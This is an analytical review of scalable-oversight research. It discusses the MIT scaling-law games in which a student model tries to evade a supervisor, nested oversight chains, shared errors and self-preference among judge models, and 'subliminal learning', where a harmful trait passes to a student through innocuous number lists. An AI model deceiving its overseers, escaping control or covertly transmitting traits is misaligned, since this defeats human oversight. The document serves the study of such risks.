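Most studies of judging compare a few judges or a few debaters, so their results do not predict how well oversight would work for an untested pair of models. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark of MIT presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, offers a formula for the probability that oversight succeeds, given the abilities of the supervisor and the student. The researchers wanted a number like those in safety rules for other technologies. For example, the United States requires a nuclear reactor to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

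### Two ratings for each model

The researchers had language models play four games against each other. In each game, a supervisor, called the Guard, tries to stop a student, called the Houdini. The researchers described these roles in the prompt and did not train the models for them.

One game is debate, where two copies of the student debate each other and the supervisor wins if it judges correctly. Another is the party game Mafia, where the supervisors play five villagers and the student plays the Mafia, whose identity is secret. Each night the Mafia player eliminates a villager, and each day everyone discusses who the Mafia might be and votes to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia player, who wins once only one villager is left. The other two games involve hidden flaws in code and a role-played containment exercise.

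The post announcing *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* lists 14 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Alibaba. The researchers gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as a supervisor and one as a student. They predicted results from the gap between the supervisor's and student's ratings, using the same Elo formula that Khan and colleagues used for their debaters. Under this formula, a supervisor rated 200 points below the student wins 24% of games, and one rated 400 points below wins 9%.

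The measure of general ability is each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Each model also has two ratings for each game.

They fitted each set of game ratings to the general ratings with a line that has a floor and a ceiling. If g is a model's general rating, its game rating E is

- E₁ when g is below g₁
- E₁ + m × (g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
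- E₂ when g is above g₂

Below g₁, a model is too weak to play the game properly, and small improvements in general ability do not raise its game rating. Above g₂, it already plays as well as anyone can. Between g₁ and g₂, its game rating rises linearly with general ability, with slope m.

A simple counting game shows why there can be a ceiling. Two players take turns to raise a count by 1 to 4, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then reaching 6, 11, 16 and 21. A model that has found this strategy can't improve its play by being more capable. The researchers had models write programs to play the game, and the ratings followed the expected shape, though less closely among the weaker models. For games whose data showed no floor or ceiling, they used a simpler line.

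### Results for debate and Mafia

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong, judges with higher general ratings also had higher game ratings, while debaters' game ratings stayed flat as their general ratings rose. The results were similar on QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts used in earlier debate studies, and on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems. On BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions, game ratings barely changed with general ratings for either judges or debaters.

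A flat line for debaters is to be expected when the same model argues both sides, because a more persuasive model is also more persuasive for the right answer. The researchers suggest that a specialised judge may remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters. Their data support only the narrower claim that debaters did not get better at misleading judges as their general ratings rose from about 1,100 to about 1,380.

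Khan and colleagues had found a more favourable trend, in which the judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. On the MIT team's chart, this would appear as a downward-sloping debater line. In one version of their paper, the MIT team treated slightly negative slopes as noise and set them to zero, which would hide a small benefit of this kind.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had four judges assess debates between the same debaters, so the researchers are wrong that nobody had explicitly compared different judges before.

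In Mafia, both sides' ratings rose with general ability, but the villagers' rose faster. Extra ability therefore helped models detect deception more than it helped them deceive. The experiments covered only games with five villagers and one Mafia player.

The code game had the opposite pattern, with a steeper line for students than for supervisors. Stronger students were more likely to produce an entry that met the rules of the game, but their flaws were no harder to detect. A game rating can therefore rise for reasons that have little to do with evading supervision.

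### When the gap predicts the result

These slopes determine whether the capability gap is enough to predict success. Suppose the supervisor has general ability g and the student has g + gap, and both are on the sloping parts of their lines. Then

supervisor's game rating = a + supervisor slope × g

student's game rating = b + student slope × (g + gap)

where a and b are constants. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

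rating difference = (a − b) + (supervisor slope − student slope) × g − student slope × gap

The middle term disappears only if the two slopes are equal. Otherwise, the result also depends on g, and two pairs with the same gap can have very different chances of success.

For example, suppose the supervisor slope is 0.5, the student slope is 1, and a supervisor at 1,000 and a student at 1,400 have equal game ratings, so the supervisor wins half the time. If both gain 400 points, the gap is still 400, but the supervisor's game rating rises by 200 and the student's by 400. The supervisor is then 200 points behind and wins only 24% of the time.

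The next table shows the supervisor's chance of winning after a 200-point rise in general ability, starting from an even chance. The three pairs of slopes are invented. The first resembles debate, the second resembles Mafia, and the third has a steeper student line, as in the code game.

| Who gains 200 points | Slopes 1 (supervisor) and 0 (student) | Slopes 1 and 0.5 | Slopes 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
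| Student only | 50% | 36% | 24% |
| Supervisor only | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| Both, at a constant gap | 76% | 64% | 36% |

In the debate column, the student slope is zero, so success depends only on the judge's ability. Debate success plotted against the gap would therefore fall if the experimenter widened the gap with weaker judges and stay flat if the experimenter used stronger debaters.

The floor and ceiling complicate this further because a line is flat there. If the supervisor reaches its ceiling first, making it more capable no longer helps, while each improvement in the student still makes oversight harder. If both are at their ceilings, the gap can widen indefinitely without affecting oversight success. In the counting game, for instance, the first player wins against any opponent.

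### Chains of supervisors

Nested oversight resembles the bootstrapping that Burns and colleagues discussed, but each model must pass oversight before it is trusted to oversee the next. The MIT researchers calculated how many steps such a chain should have but did not run one.

Oversight has to succeed at every step, so the chance for the whole chain is the product of the chances for the steps. The researchers assumed that the steps are equally spaced in general ability. If both slopes are 1, the formula for n steps is

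success = (1 + 10^((D − A + A/n) / 400))^(−n)

A is the general gap, the final student's general rating minus the first supervisor's. D is the domain gap, the same subtraction using their game ratings.

Suppose A is 400 and the domain gap D is 0. The final student then plays no better than the first supervisor despite being 400 points more capable. The game must therefore favour supervisors, and a supervisor would be 400 game points ahead of a student with the same general ability and would win 91% of the time.

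In a single step, the student's extra ability cancels this advantage, so the supervisor wins 50% of the time. With two steps, the student at each step is only 200 points more capable than its supervisor, which leaves the supervisor 200 game points ahead. It wins each step 76% of the time and both steps 57.7% of the time. With three steps, it wins each one 82% of the time, but the chance of winning all three drops to 55.7% because there is one more step at which it can fail.

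The last column of the table applies the same formula to a game in which a supervisor has an even chance of beating a student of equal ability.

| Steps | Game that favours supervisors (D = 0) | Even game (D = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 55.7% | 3.2% |

In the even game, adding steps makes oversight less likely to succeed. One step is provably best whenever both slopes are 1 and the domain gap equals the general gap. In games that favour supervisors very strongly, the best number of steps approaches one step per 174 points of general ability.

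They also report that a wider general gap makes oversight easier if the domain gap stays the same, a result they call counterintuitive. For example, with a domain gap (D) of 0 and a general gap (A) of 800, the best chain has five steps and succeeds 88% of the time. But D can stay at 0 only if the game also changes so that the supervisor's advantage over an equally capable student grows from 400 points to 800.

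In a fixed game, doubling A to 800 raises D to 400, and the best chain has four steps and a 33% chance of success. The four steps amount to two copies of the two-step chain, so this chance is 57.7% squared. Each further 400 points multiplies it by about 0.58 again, so oversight of a student 2,000 points above the first supervisor would succeed only about 6% of the time. A wider gap therefore makes oversight harder in any one game with equal slopes.

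When the slopes are unequal, the later steps of a chain differ in difficulty from the earlier ones because they involve more capable models. If the supervisor's slope is steeper, as in Mafia and debate, the later steps are easier, and the best number of steps grows with the gap. In the code game, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, and one step is best at larger gaps.

The multiplication is valid only if the steps are independent. The researchers note that in real oversight, errors at one step might compound or weaken errors at later ones. For example, a model that had fooled its supervisor might not try to catch deception by the next model it supervises. The chain also requires that a model which passes oversight becomes trustworthy, but winning a game of Mafia against a model gives no reason to trust it afterwards.

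### The published success rates

Using the fitted lines and the best number of steps, the researchers estimated that oversight at a general Elo gap of 400 succeeds 51.7% of the time for debate, 13.5% for Mafia and about 10% for each of the other two games. These estimates fall further for stronger students.

The debate figure of 51.7% looks much better than the others, but a judge would score 50% by guessing. If the 51.7% came from a single step, it would correspond to a rating advantage of only about 12 points. The researchers acknowledge the 50% baseline and explain that their debate curve levels off near it. In an earlier post, they say that success in their games quickly falls to zero beyond a gap of around 1,000 points, which cannot be right for debate.

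Because of this baseline, the Elo formula also fits debate imperfectly. Under the formula, a supervisor's chance of winning approaches zero as its rating falls further behind, but a debate judge can always guess and be right some of the time.

The paper says that random players almost never win the games other than debate. For Mafia, this seems wrong. Suppose each daytime vote eliminated a random player and the game began with a night. Four villagers and the Mafia player would remain for the first vote, so the villagers would win immediately with a probability of 1/5. If not, the next vote would be among three players, with a chance of 1/3. In total the villagers would win

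1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 47%

of games, or 37.5% if the game began with a day. A skilled Mafia player could push the villagers below this level by steering the discussion, so 13.5% is possible. But a straight line with no floor would eventually predict such a low rate whatever the players did.

Each of the four rates also applies only to one starting supervisor strength. Because the slopes differ, a student 400 points above a stronger supervisor would have a different chance of winning. The paper's abstract gives the gap but not the supervisor's strength, so the abstract alone doesn't show which pairs of models the rates describe.

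The researchers hope that the same method can one day be applied to more realistic games to estimate the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control. They also calculate that if each attempt at oversight had a 10% chance of failing irreversibly and developers made one attempt a year, the chance of having avoided failure would drop to half after about 6.6 years.

Estimating small risks this way would take far more data. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the reactor standard, corresponds to a lead of about 1,600 Elo points in the game. In one of the games, each pair of models played 50 rounds. A supervisor that won all 50 could still have a true failure rate as high as about 6%.

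### Ratings as a measure of distance

Every success rate at a gap of 400 Elo points is an extrapolation, because the widest gap between any two models in the study was 274 points. The weakest, Llama 3.2 3B, had a general rating of 1,103, and the strongest, a version of GPT-4o, had 1,377.

A small error in a fitted slope matters more at larger Elo gaps. Suppose the formula predicts that the supervisor wins 50% of the time at a gap of 400, but the true student slope is 0.1 higher than the fitted one. If the lines are accurate at the supervisor's level, the student is 40 points stronger than predicted and the supervisor wins 44% of the time. If the formula instead predicts 50% at a gap of 1,000, the same slope error makes the student 100 points stronger than predicted, and the supervisor wins 36% of the time.

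The researchers also calculated the success rates as if no model reaches a ceiling, although their fitted function includes one because they expect every game to have a point beyond which extra ability doesn't help. Models released since 2025 are much more capable than those in the study, so researchers could now check the extrapolated part of the lines by having newer models play the same games.

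The general ratings come from Chatbot Arena, which measures which answers people prefer, and people may prefer an answer for its tone or formatting. If a developer improved only the style of a model's answers, the model's general rating would rise without it becoming a better supervisor, and the fitted slope would be too shallow. The researchers suspect that this explains some of the odd results among weaker models in the counting game.

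Developers can also influence the ratings directly. An audit of Chatbot Arena by researchers at Cohere, Princeton and other institutions found that a few developers could privately test many versions of a model and release only the best-scoring one (described in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 411*). Meta tested as many as 27 in a single month. If 27 equally good versions each had a random rating error of about 10 points, the highest-scoring one would be rated about 20 points too high. That error is small compared with 400 points but noticeable in a range of 274.

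Each line also covers models from different families. Google and Meta built 11 of the 14 models, and the four with the highest general ratings came from OpenAI and Google. If Meta's models were poor judges for their level, the judges' line would look steeper than it is within any single family. The Elo formula also gives each model one rating per role, so it can't represent a judge that is unusually good or bad at assessing its own family. Comparing the formula's errors on same-developer pairs and mixed pairs in the existing data would test for this.

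Another assumption is that rating differences add up, so if A is 300 points above B and B is 300 above C, A should be 600 above C. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) shows that this can fail, using the chess program Stockfish at several strength settings.

| Match | Score of the stronger setting | Rating difference implied by the score |
|---|---|---|
| 2500 against 2000 | 93.8% | 470 |
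| 2000 against the lowest setting | 100% (200 wins in 200 games) | Too large to measure |
| 2500 against the lowest setting | 93.9% (18 losses in 400 games) | 474 |

Stockfish rates its 2500 setting 1,150 points above its lowest setting, which implies a score of about 99.9%. But the 2500 setting did worse against the lowest setting than the 2000 setting did. Each setting beat the one below it, so the order was right, but no set of Elo ratings could reproduce all three results. The cause is unknown and may be specific to engines playing below full strength. Still, the MIT estimates at a gap of 400 depend on rating differences being additive, because no two models in the study were that far apart.

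### Citations that reduce the result to a gap

The abstract of the MIT paper describes oversight success as a function of two quantities, "the capabilities of the overseer and the system being overseen". *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses one, describing the result as the probability of success "as a function of the capability gap". *Minimal Oversight* (2026) similarly cites the paper for empirical relationships between oversight success and capability gaps.

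This wording would mislead someone who used it to predict the effect of stronger debaters. On three of the four debate datasets, the ratings imply that a judge's success would barely change if the debaters became more capable, however wide the gap, but would change if the judge became more capable. The wording is natural, since the MIT researchers plot their nested results against the general gap. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the paper more accurately, as work on how oversight performance scales with model performance.

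Clark found the results slightly reassuring and concluded that people could supervise more capable AI systems by limiting how fast those systems act. In Clark's example, a "dumb" supervisor could manage a genius if it took 100 actions for each one the genius took. This may be true, but the paper did not test it. The extra steps in nested oversight are extra models, each more capable than the last, and the formula has no variable for the speed of either side.

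Clark also quotes the estimate for a 400-point gap from an earlier abstract, which put success "below 52%" without naming the game with the highest rate. That game was debate, where guessing succeeds 50% of the time. Success rates in the other games were below 14%, so the 52% figure does not describe oversight in general.

Nobody has yet compared these estimates with oversight in practice. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which reviews the field, there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

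## Replacing the model family

An Elo rating measures how often a model wins, so two supervisors with the same rating may still miss different mistakes. Researchers can test whether this affects the result by replacing a supervisor with an equally capable one from another developer.

Few experiments have isolated the effect of changing the model family. EleutherAI tested a mixed-family pair without a same-family pair for comparison, and the debate studies that used judges from several families also varied the judges' strength.

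### Measuring shared mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On yes-no questions, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If one is right on a share a of the questions and the other on a share b, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

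chance agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Suppose a student and a supervisor each answer 80 of 100 yes-no questions correctly. Their chance agreement is 0.68, which is 0.64 for both being right plus 0.04 for both being wrong. Their similarity depends on how many of their mistakes, 20 each, fall on the same questions.

| Shared mistakes | Observed agreement | Similarity | Student mistakes the supervisor gets right |
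|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 | 20 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 | 16 |
| 12 | 84% | 0.5 | 8 |
| 20 | 100% | 1 | 0 |

Both models score 80% in every row, so the capability gap is always zero, but the supervisor could correct anywhere from none to all of the student's mistakes.

Other researchers had introduced this formula to compare image classifiers with people. Goel and colleagues refined it into CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which counts two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question as a disagreement and uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers. To calculate agreement on one question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products. If one model gives yes 90% and no 10%, and the other gives yes 60% and no 40%, their agreement is 0.54 + 0.04, or 0.58. Chance agreement is calculated from the average probability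 that each model gives to the right answer, assuming that each spreads the rest evenly over the wrong options.

A similarity above zero does not prove that two models have a common flaw, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose both models get every question right in the easy half of a test and 60% right in the hard half, with unrelated mistakes. Each scores 80% overall, and they agree on 76% of the questions, compared with the 68% expected by chance from their overall scores. Their similarity is therefore (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.25, entirely because the questions differ in difficulty.

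### Twelve pairs on fifteen tasks

Goel and colleagues used the measure to study weak-to-strong training. Their four supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and came from Google, Alibaba, Meta and Microsoft. Their three students had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from Google, Alibaba and Meta. They trained all 12 pairs on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks, using the confidence loss.

Each student's gain was its improvement over its own starting accuracy, measured by training only a simple classifier on top of the unmodified model. Students gained more on tasks where they and their supervisors made different mistakes. The correlation between student-supervisor similarity and gain was −0.85.

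Much of this correlation reflects the supervisor's lead over the untrained student. A supervisor that is far ahead disagrees with the student more often and has more to teach it. Controlling for the difference in accuracy weakened the correlation to −0.35 (p < 0.01). Squaring the correlations shows that similarity accounts for about 72% of the variation before this correction and about 12% of the remaining variation after it.

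Similarity also varied mostly between tasks, and little between pairs of models on the same task. The correlation therefore helps predict which tasks will benefit from weak-to-strong training. It is much weaker evidence about which supervisor to choose for a given task, which is what a family swap would test.

The average accuracies show how the models compared:

| Model | Accuracy | Above the untrained student |
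|---|---|---|
| Student before weak-to-strong training | 75.1% | |
| Supervisor | 79.2% | +4.1 |
| Student after weak-to-strong training | 82.5% | +7.4 |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3% | +11.2 |

The "weak" supervisor was 4.1 points more accurate than the student at the start. It had been fine-tuned on the task and the student had not. The capability gap was therefore −4.1 points before training, but 7.1 points if the strong ceiling is the measure of the student's capability. PGR is

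(82.5 − 79.2) / (86.3 − 79.2) = 3.3 / 7.1, or about 0.46

This is the PGR of the averages, which may differ from the average PGR of the 180 runs.

Goel and colleagues also tried three other small models as supervisors but removed them from the analysis. Some students got worse after learning from these models, because the models were less accurate than the untrained student. The correlation therefore describes only supervisors that start out more accurate than their students. The excluded models were closer to the situation that worries safety researchers, in which people supervise a superhuman model.

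The strong ceiling was not a true ceiling, because the students learned things from their supervisors that correct labels alone had not brought out. On test questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the students were right 42.2% of the time. When both models were wrong, the students were right only about 12% of the time, roughly the rate at which answers change when the same model trains on a different random sample. A student that answered correctly whenever either the supervisor or the ceiling model did would score 89.2%. With that score as the ceiling, PGR would be 0.33.

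The results for each pair also allow a small comparison of the effect of replacing the model family. The table gives each student's accuracy on the questions that its supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong.

| Supervisor | Gemma student | Qwen student | Llama student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (Google) | 45.2% | 34.9% | 40.1% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 47.1% | 36.9% | 39.6% |
| Llama (Meta) | 46.2% | 36.2% | 41.7% |
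| Phi-2 (Microsoft) | 50.2% | 44.2% | 44.2% |

In the first three rows, each supervisor teaches one student from its own family and two from other families, so differences in strength cancel out. The three same-family pairs average 41.3% and the six mixed pairs 40.7%. On questions that only the ceiling model got right, where a student does better by ignoring its supervisor, the averages are 72.6% and 72.8%. Sharing a developer made no visible difference on either kind of question.

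The choice of supervisor mattered more. Students learned most from Phi-2, at 46.2% on average, but they also followed more of its mistakes. On questions that only the ceiling model got right, Phi-2's students averaged 69.3%, about three points below the other supervisors' students.

Goel and colleagues describe their findings only as correlations. To show that similarity causes smaller gains, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its partner without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

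### Judges and the models that resemble them

Judges also gave higher scores to models more similar to them in an experiment by Goel and colleagues. Nine open-weight models judged written answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam-style questions, without an answer key. Similarity and score were correlated for all nine judges, with an average correlation of 0.84. After the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

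A judge that accepts any answer matching its own would produce this pattern. In the invented example, where the student and judge make 20 mistakes each, such a judge would accept 84% of the student's answers if the two shared 12 mistakes and 68% if they shared four. The student's real score is 80% in both cases.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same effect when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A weak supervisor might likewise penalise a strong student for being right.

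Family can also affect judgements of style and quality, where there may be no single right answer. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four model families compared answers from the same four families, but no judge assessed its own answers. Average support was 0.551 for other models from the judge's own family and 0.483 for models from other families, where 0.5 means winning half the comparisons.

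Measuring this for a single family is harder than it looks. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the other families' answers about 0.460 on average, a difference of 0.160 that looks like strong favouritism. But the other judges liked Qwen's answers too. The Yi judge supported Yi and the other families almost equally, which looks like perfect fairness, but other judges rated Yi's answers poorly. The researchers therefore kept the family being judged fixed and changed only the judge:

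| Family being judged | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.034 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | +0.076 |

Qwen and Yi have the same bias. The differences remained when the researchers controlled for human judgements of quality on a smaller set of answers. Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable each answer was to the judge. Judges gave each token of same-family text about twice the probability they gave tokens of text from other families. Adding this measure to the analysis reduced the family effect by 61%. This suggests, but does not prove, that much of the apparent family bias comes from a preference for familiar text.

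This is relevant to Kenton and colleagues' suspicion that their Gemini judges overrated text from Gemini models. A few points of favouritism would matter little when one answer is much better than the other, but could decide comparisons between similar answers, which are common when a developer trains a model on a judge's preferences.

### How well the family label predicts shared errors

If models from the same developer reliably shared more mistakes than models from different developers, model family would be a good enough guide to how much two models' mistakes overlap. Three studies have measured the difference.

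Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated the correlation between judges' errors. The last column is the same-family figure minus the different-family figure, so a positive number means that models from the same family share more errors.

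| Study | Models and task | Same family minus different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 349 open models, exam questions | +0.066 |
| Kim and colleagues | 71 models, exam questions | +0.022 |
| Kohli | 9 judges, logical relations between sentences | +0.047 |
| Kohli | 9 judges, choosing the better reply (RewardBench) | +0.109 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 open-weight judges, RewardBench | −0.078 |
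| Hossain and colleagues | 10 open-weight judges, UltraFeedback | +0.19 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 leading commercial judges, RewardBench | about −0.02 |

Differences between same-family and cross-family pairs usually go in the expected direction, but their size varies a great deal and they sometimes reverse. Some of the comparisons are also weak. Kohli's panel had only two same-family pairs. The ten judges of Hossain and colleagues were five models, each run with two prompts, so each same-family pair was the same model with different prompts. Even those pairs shared fewer errors than unrelated models did on RewardBench.

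How often two models choose the same wrong answer can depend more on their accuracy than on whether they come from the same company. In the 71-model set, two models from the same company did so about 2 percentage points more often, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so about 13 points more often. In the 349-model set, a shared company added more (7 points) than higher accuracy did (5 points), and a shared architecture added a further 8 points.

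Goel and colleagues found that, among models from different developers, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes on two large benchmarks. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so question difficulty probably does not explain the trend.

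Studies with newer models have found similar results. The three pairs of judges with the most correlated errors on Kohli's panel all came from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions of similar difficulty, so shared difficulty explained little of it. In Hossain and colleagues' study, pairs of leading judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, and pairs of Gemini models averaged 0.40. Two small Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed used to train them had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39.

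In pairs of one leading judge and one small open-weight judge, the two judges' mistakes had a correlation of only 0.07. Their unequal accuracy, about 89% and 66% on average, limits the correlation, but only to close to 0.5. A supervisor much weaker than its student may therefore make quite different mistakes from it, even if both come from the same developer. If all the models in an experiment become more capable together, their mistakes may become more alike while the gap stays constant. A finding from small models could then fail to carry over to larger ones, even with the same capability gap.

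### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Sharing a base model (the same starting weights) can matter in a way that error overlap does not capture. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described "subliminal learning", and *Nature* published a later version of the work in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a supervisor to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard replies that contain anything else and fine-tune a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often answers "cat", although its fine-tuning data included neither the instruction nor any mention of cats.

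The trait can be harmful. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) instructed a supervisor to be evil and trained students from the same family on 40,000 of its number lists. Human raters judged 38.0% of the students' answers to open questions unsafe, compared with 3.3% for students of an ordinary supervisor.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found that number lists largely fail to pass on a trait unless supervisor and student share a base model. Later results are mixed. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers from an OLMo supervisor, and OLMo students on numbers from a Qwen supervisor. They tested preferences for three animals, and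 none clearly transferred. For example, the OLMo student named dogs 13.2% of the time, compared with 11.9% before training.

Feng and colleagues used far more data, a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Qwen student trained on these lists named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had a single training run.

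Dong and colleagues found clearer transfer between families. They gave a Qwen supervisor the identity of another company's model, such as GPT or Claude, removed every mention of those names from its output, and trained a Gemma student on the result. They compared this student with one trained on text from an ordinary Qwen model, because text from another family can change a student even without a planted trait. All five planted identities eventually became the student's top-ranked answer, and four of the five effects were stronger with 150,000 examples than with 20,000. Animal and plant preferences also crossed families, though more weakly than within one.

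The training method matters as well as the model family. Nief and colleagues found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and argued that it comes from LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Feng and colleagues found that training all the weights also transmits the preference if the student sees enough examples, between 500,000 and a million in their tests. An experiment with a small dataset could therefore miss an effect that appears with more data.

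So the original claim is a strong tendency with exceptions. It also concerns base models, a narrower category than families. Two sizes of Qwen come from the same developer and learned from similar data, but they start from different weights. The models in OpenAI's 2023 grid differed in size in the same way. The label "same family" therefore covers both a supervisor that starts from the student's exact weights and one that merely learned from similar data.

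In a scaling check, a supervisor might change the student in ways that no one can see in the supervisor's labels. If the two models share a base model, the student might adopt some of the supervisor's aims or habits along with the task. Ordinary tests of the task would not reveal this, and the measured similarity of the two models' mistakes might not change either. Researchers therefore need to report whether the models share a base model and to test the student for traits outside the task.

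### People as supervisors from outside every family

Replacing the model family is informative only if the new supervisor is as accurate as the old one and shares fewer mistakes with the student. The results above show that changing the developer does not guarantee this. The experimenter can check both conditions before training by having both supervisors and the student answer the same few hundred questions with known answers.

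Suppose three supervisors all score 80%. The first comes from the student's family and has a similarity of 0.5 with the student. The second and third come from other developers and have similarities of 0.5 and 0.1. If the student learns equally well from the first two and better from the third, the overlap in mistakes probably matters and the developer probably does not. If it learns better from the second and third than from the first, something else about the family matters, such as a shared base model. An experiment with only a same-family supervisor and one from another developer could not separate these explanations.

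Human supervisors would be a larger change than any of these. They share no weights, architecture or training method with the student, and their mistakes may be more varied than those of AI supervisors. Kohli estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth, using the formula

effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average error correlation)

For the nine AI judges, with an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Across three sets of questions, the AI panel was worth 2.2 to 2.5 votes, while panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8. Keeping only one AI judge per company did not help, because the seven remaining judges were worth 1.9 votes. The comparison probably favours people, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators, so an AI judge counted as wrong whenever it disagreed with that majority.

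People make varied mistakes, but that does not show how closely one person's mistakes match a student's, which none of these studies measured. If the overlap is small, the results of Goel and colleagues suggest that a student would gain more from human labels than from those of an equally accurate AI supervisor. Burns and colleagues, however, feared that students would find human mistakes easy to imitate. Both could be true, because a student whose mistakes differ from a person's before training could still pick up that person's mistakes quickly during training. An experiment with human supervisors would need to measure the student's agreement with their mistakes both before and during training.

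This overlap is also harder to measure for superhuman students. Researchers can observe how often a person and a model agree on any question, but to calculate chance agreement they must know how accurate each of them is. They could measure the overlap on tasks with an answer key, but would have to assume that it stays the same on tasks that people cannot check.
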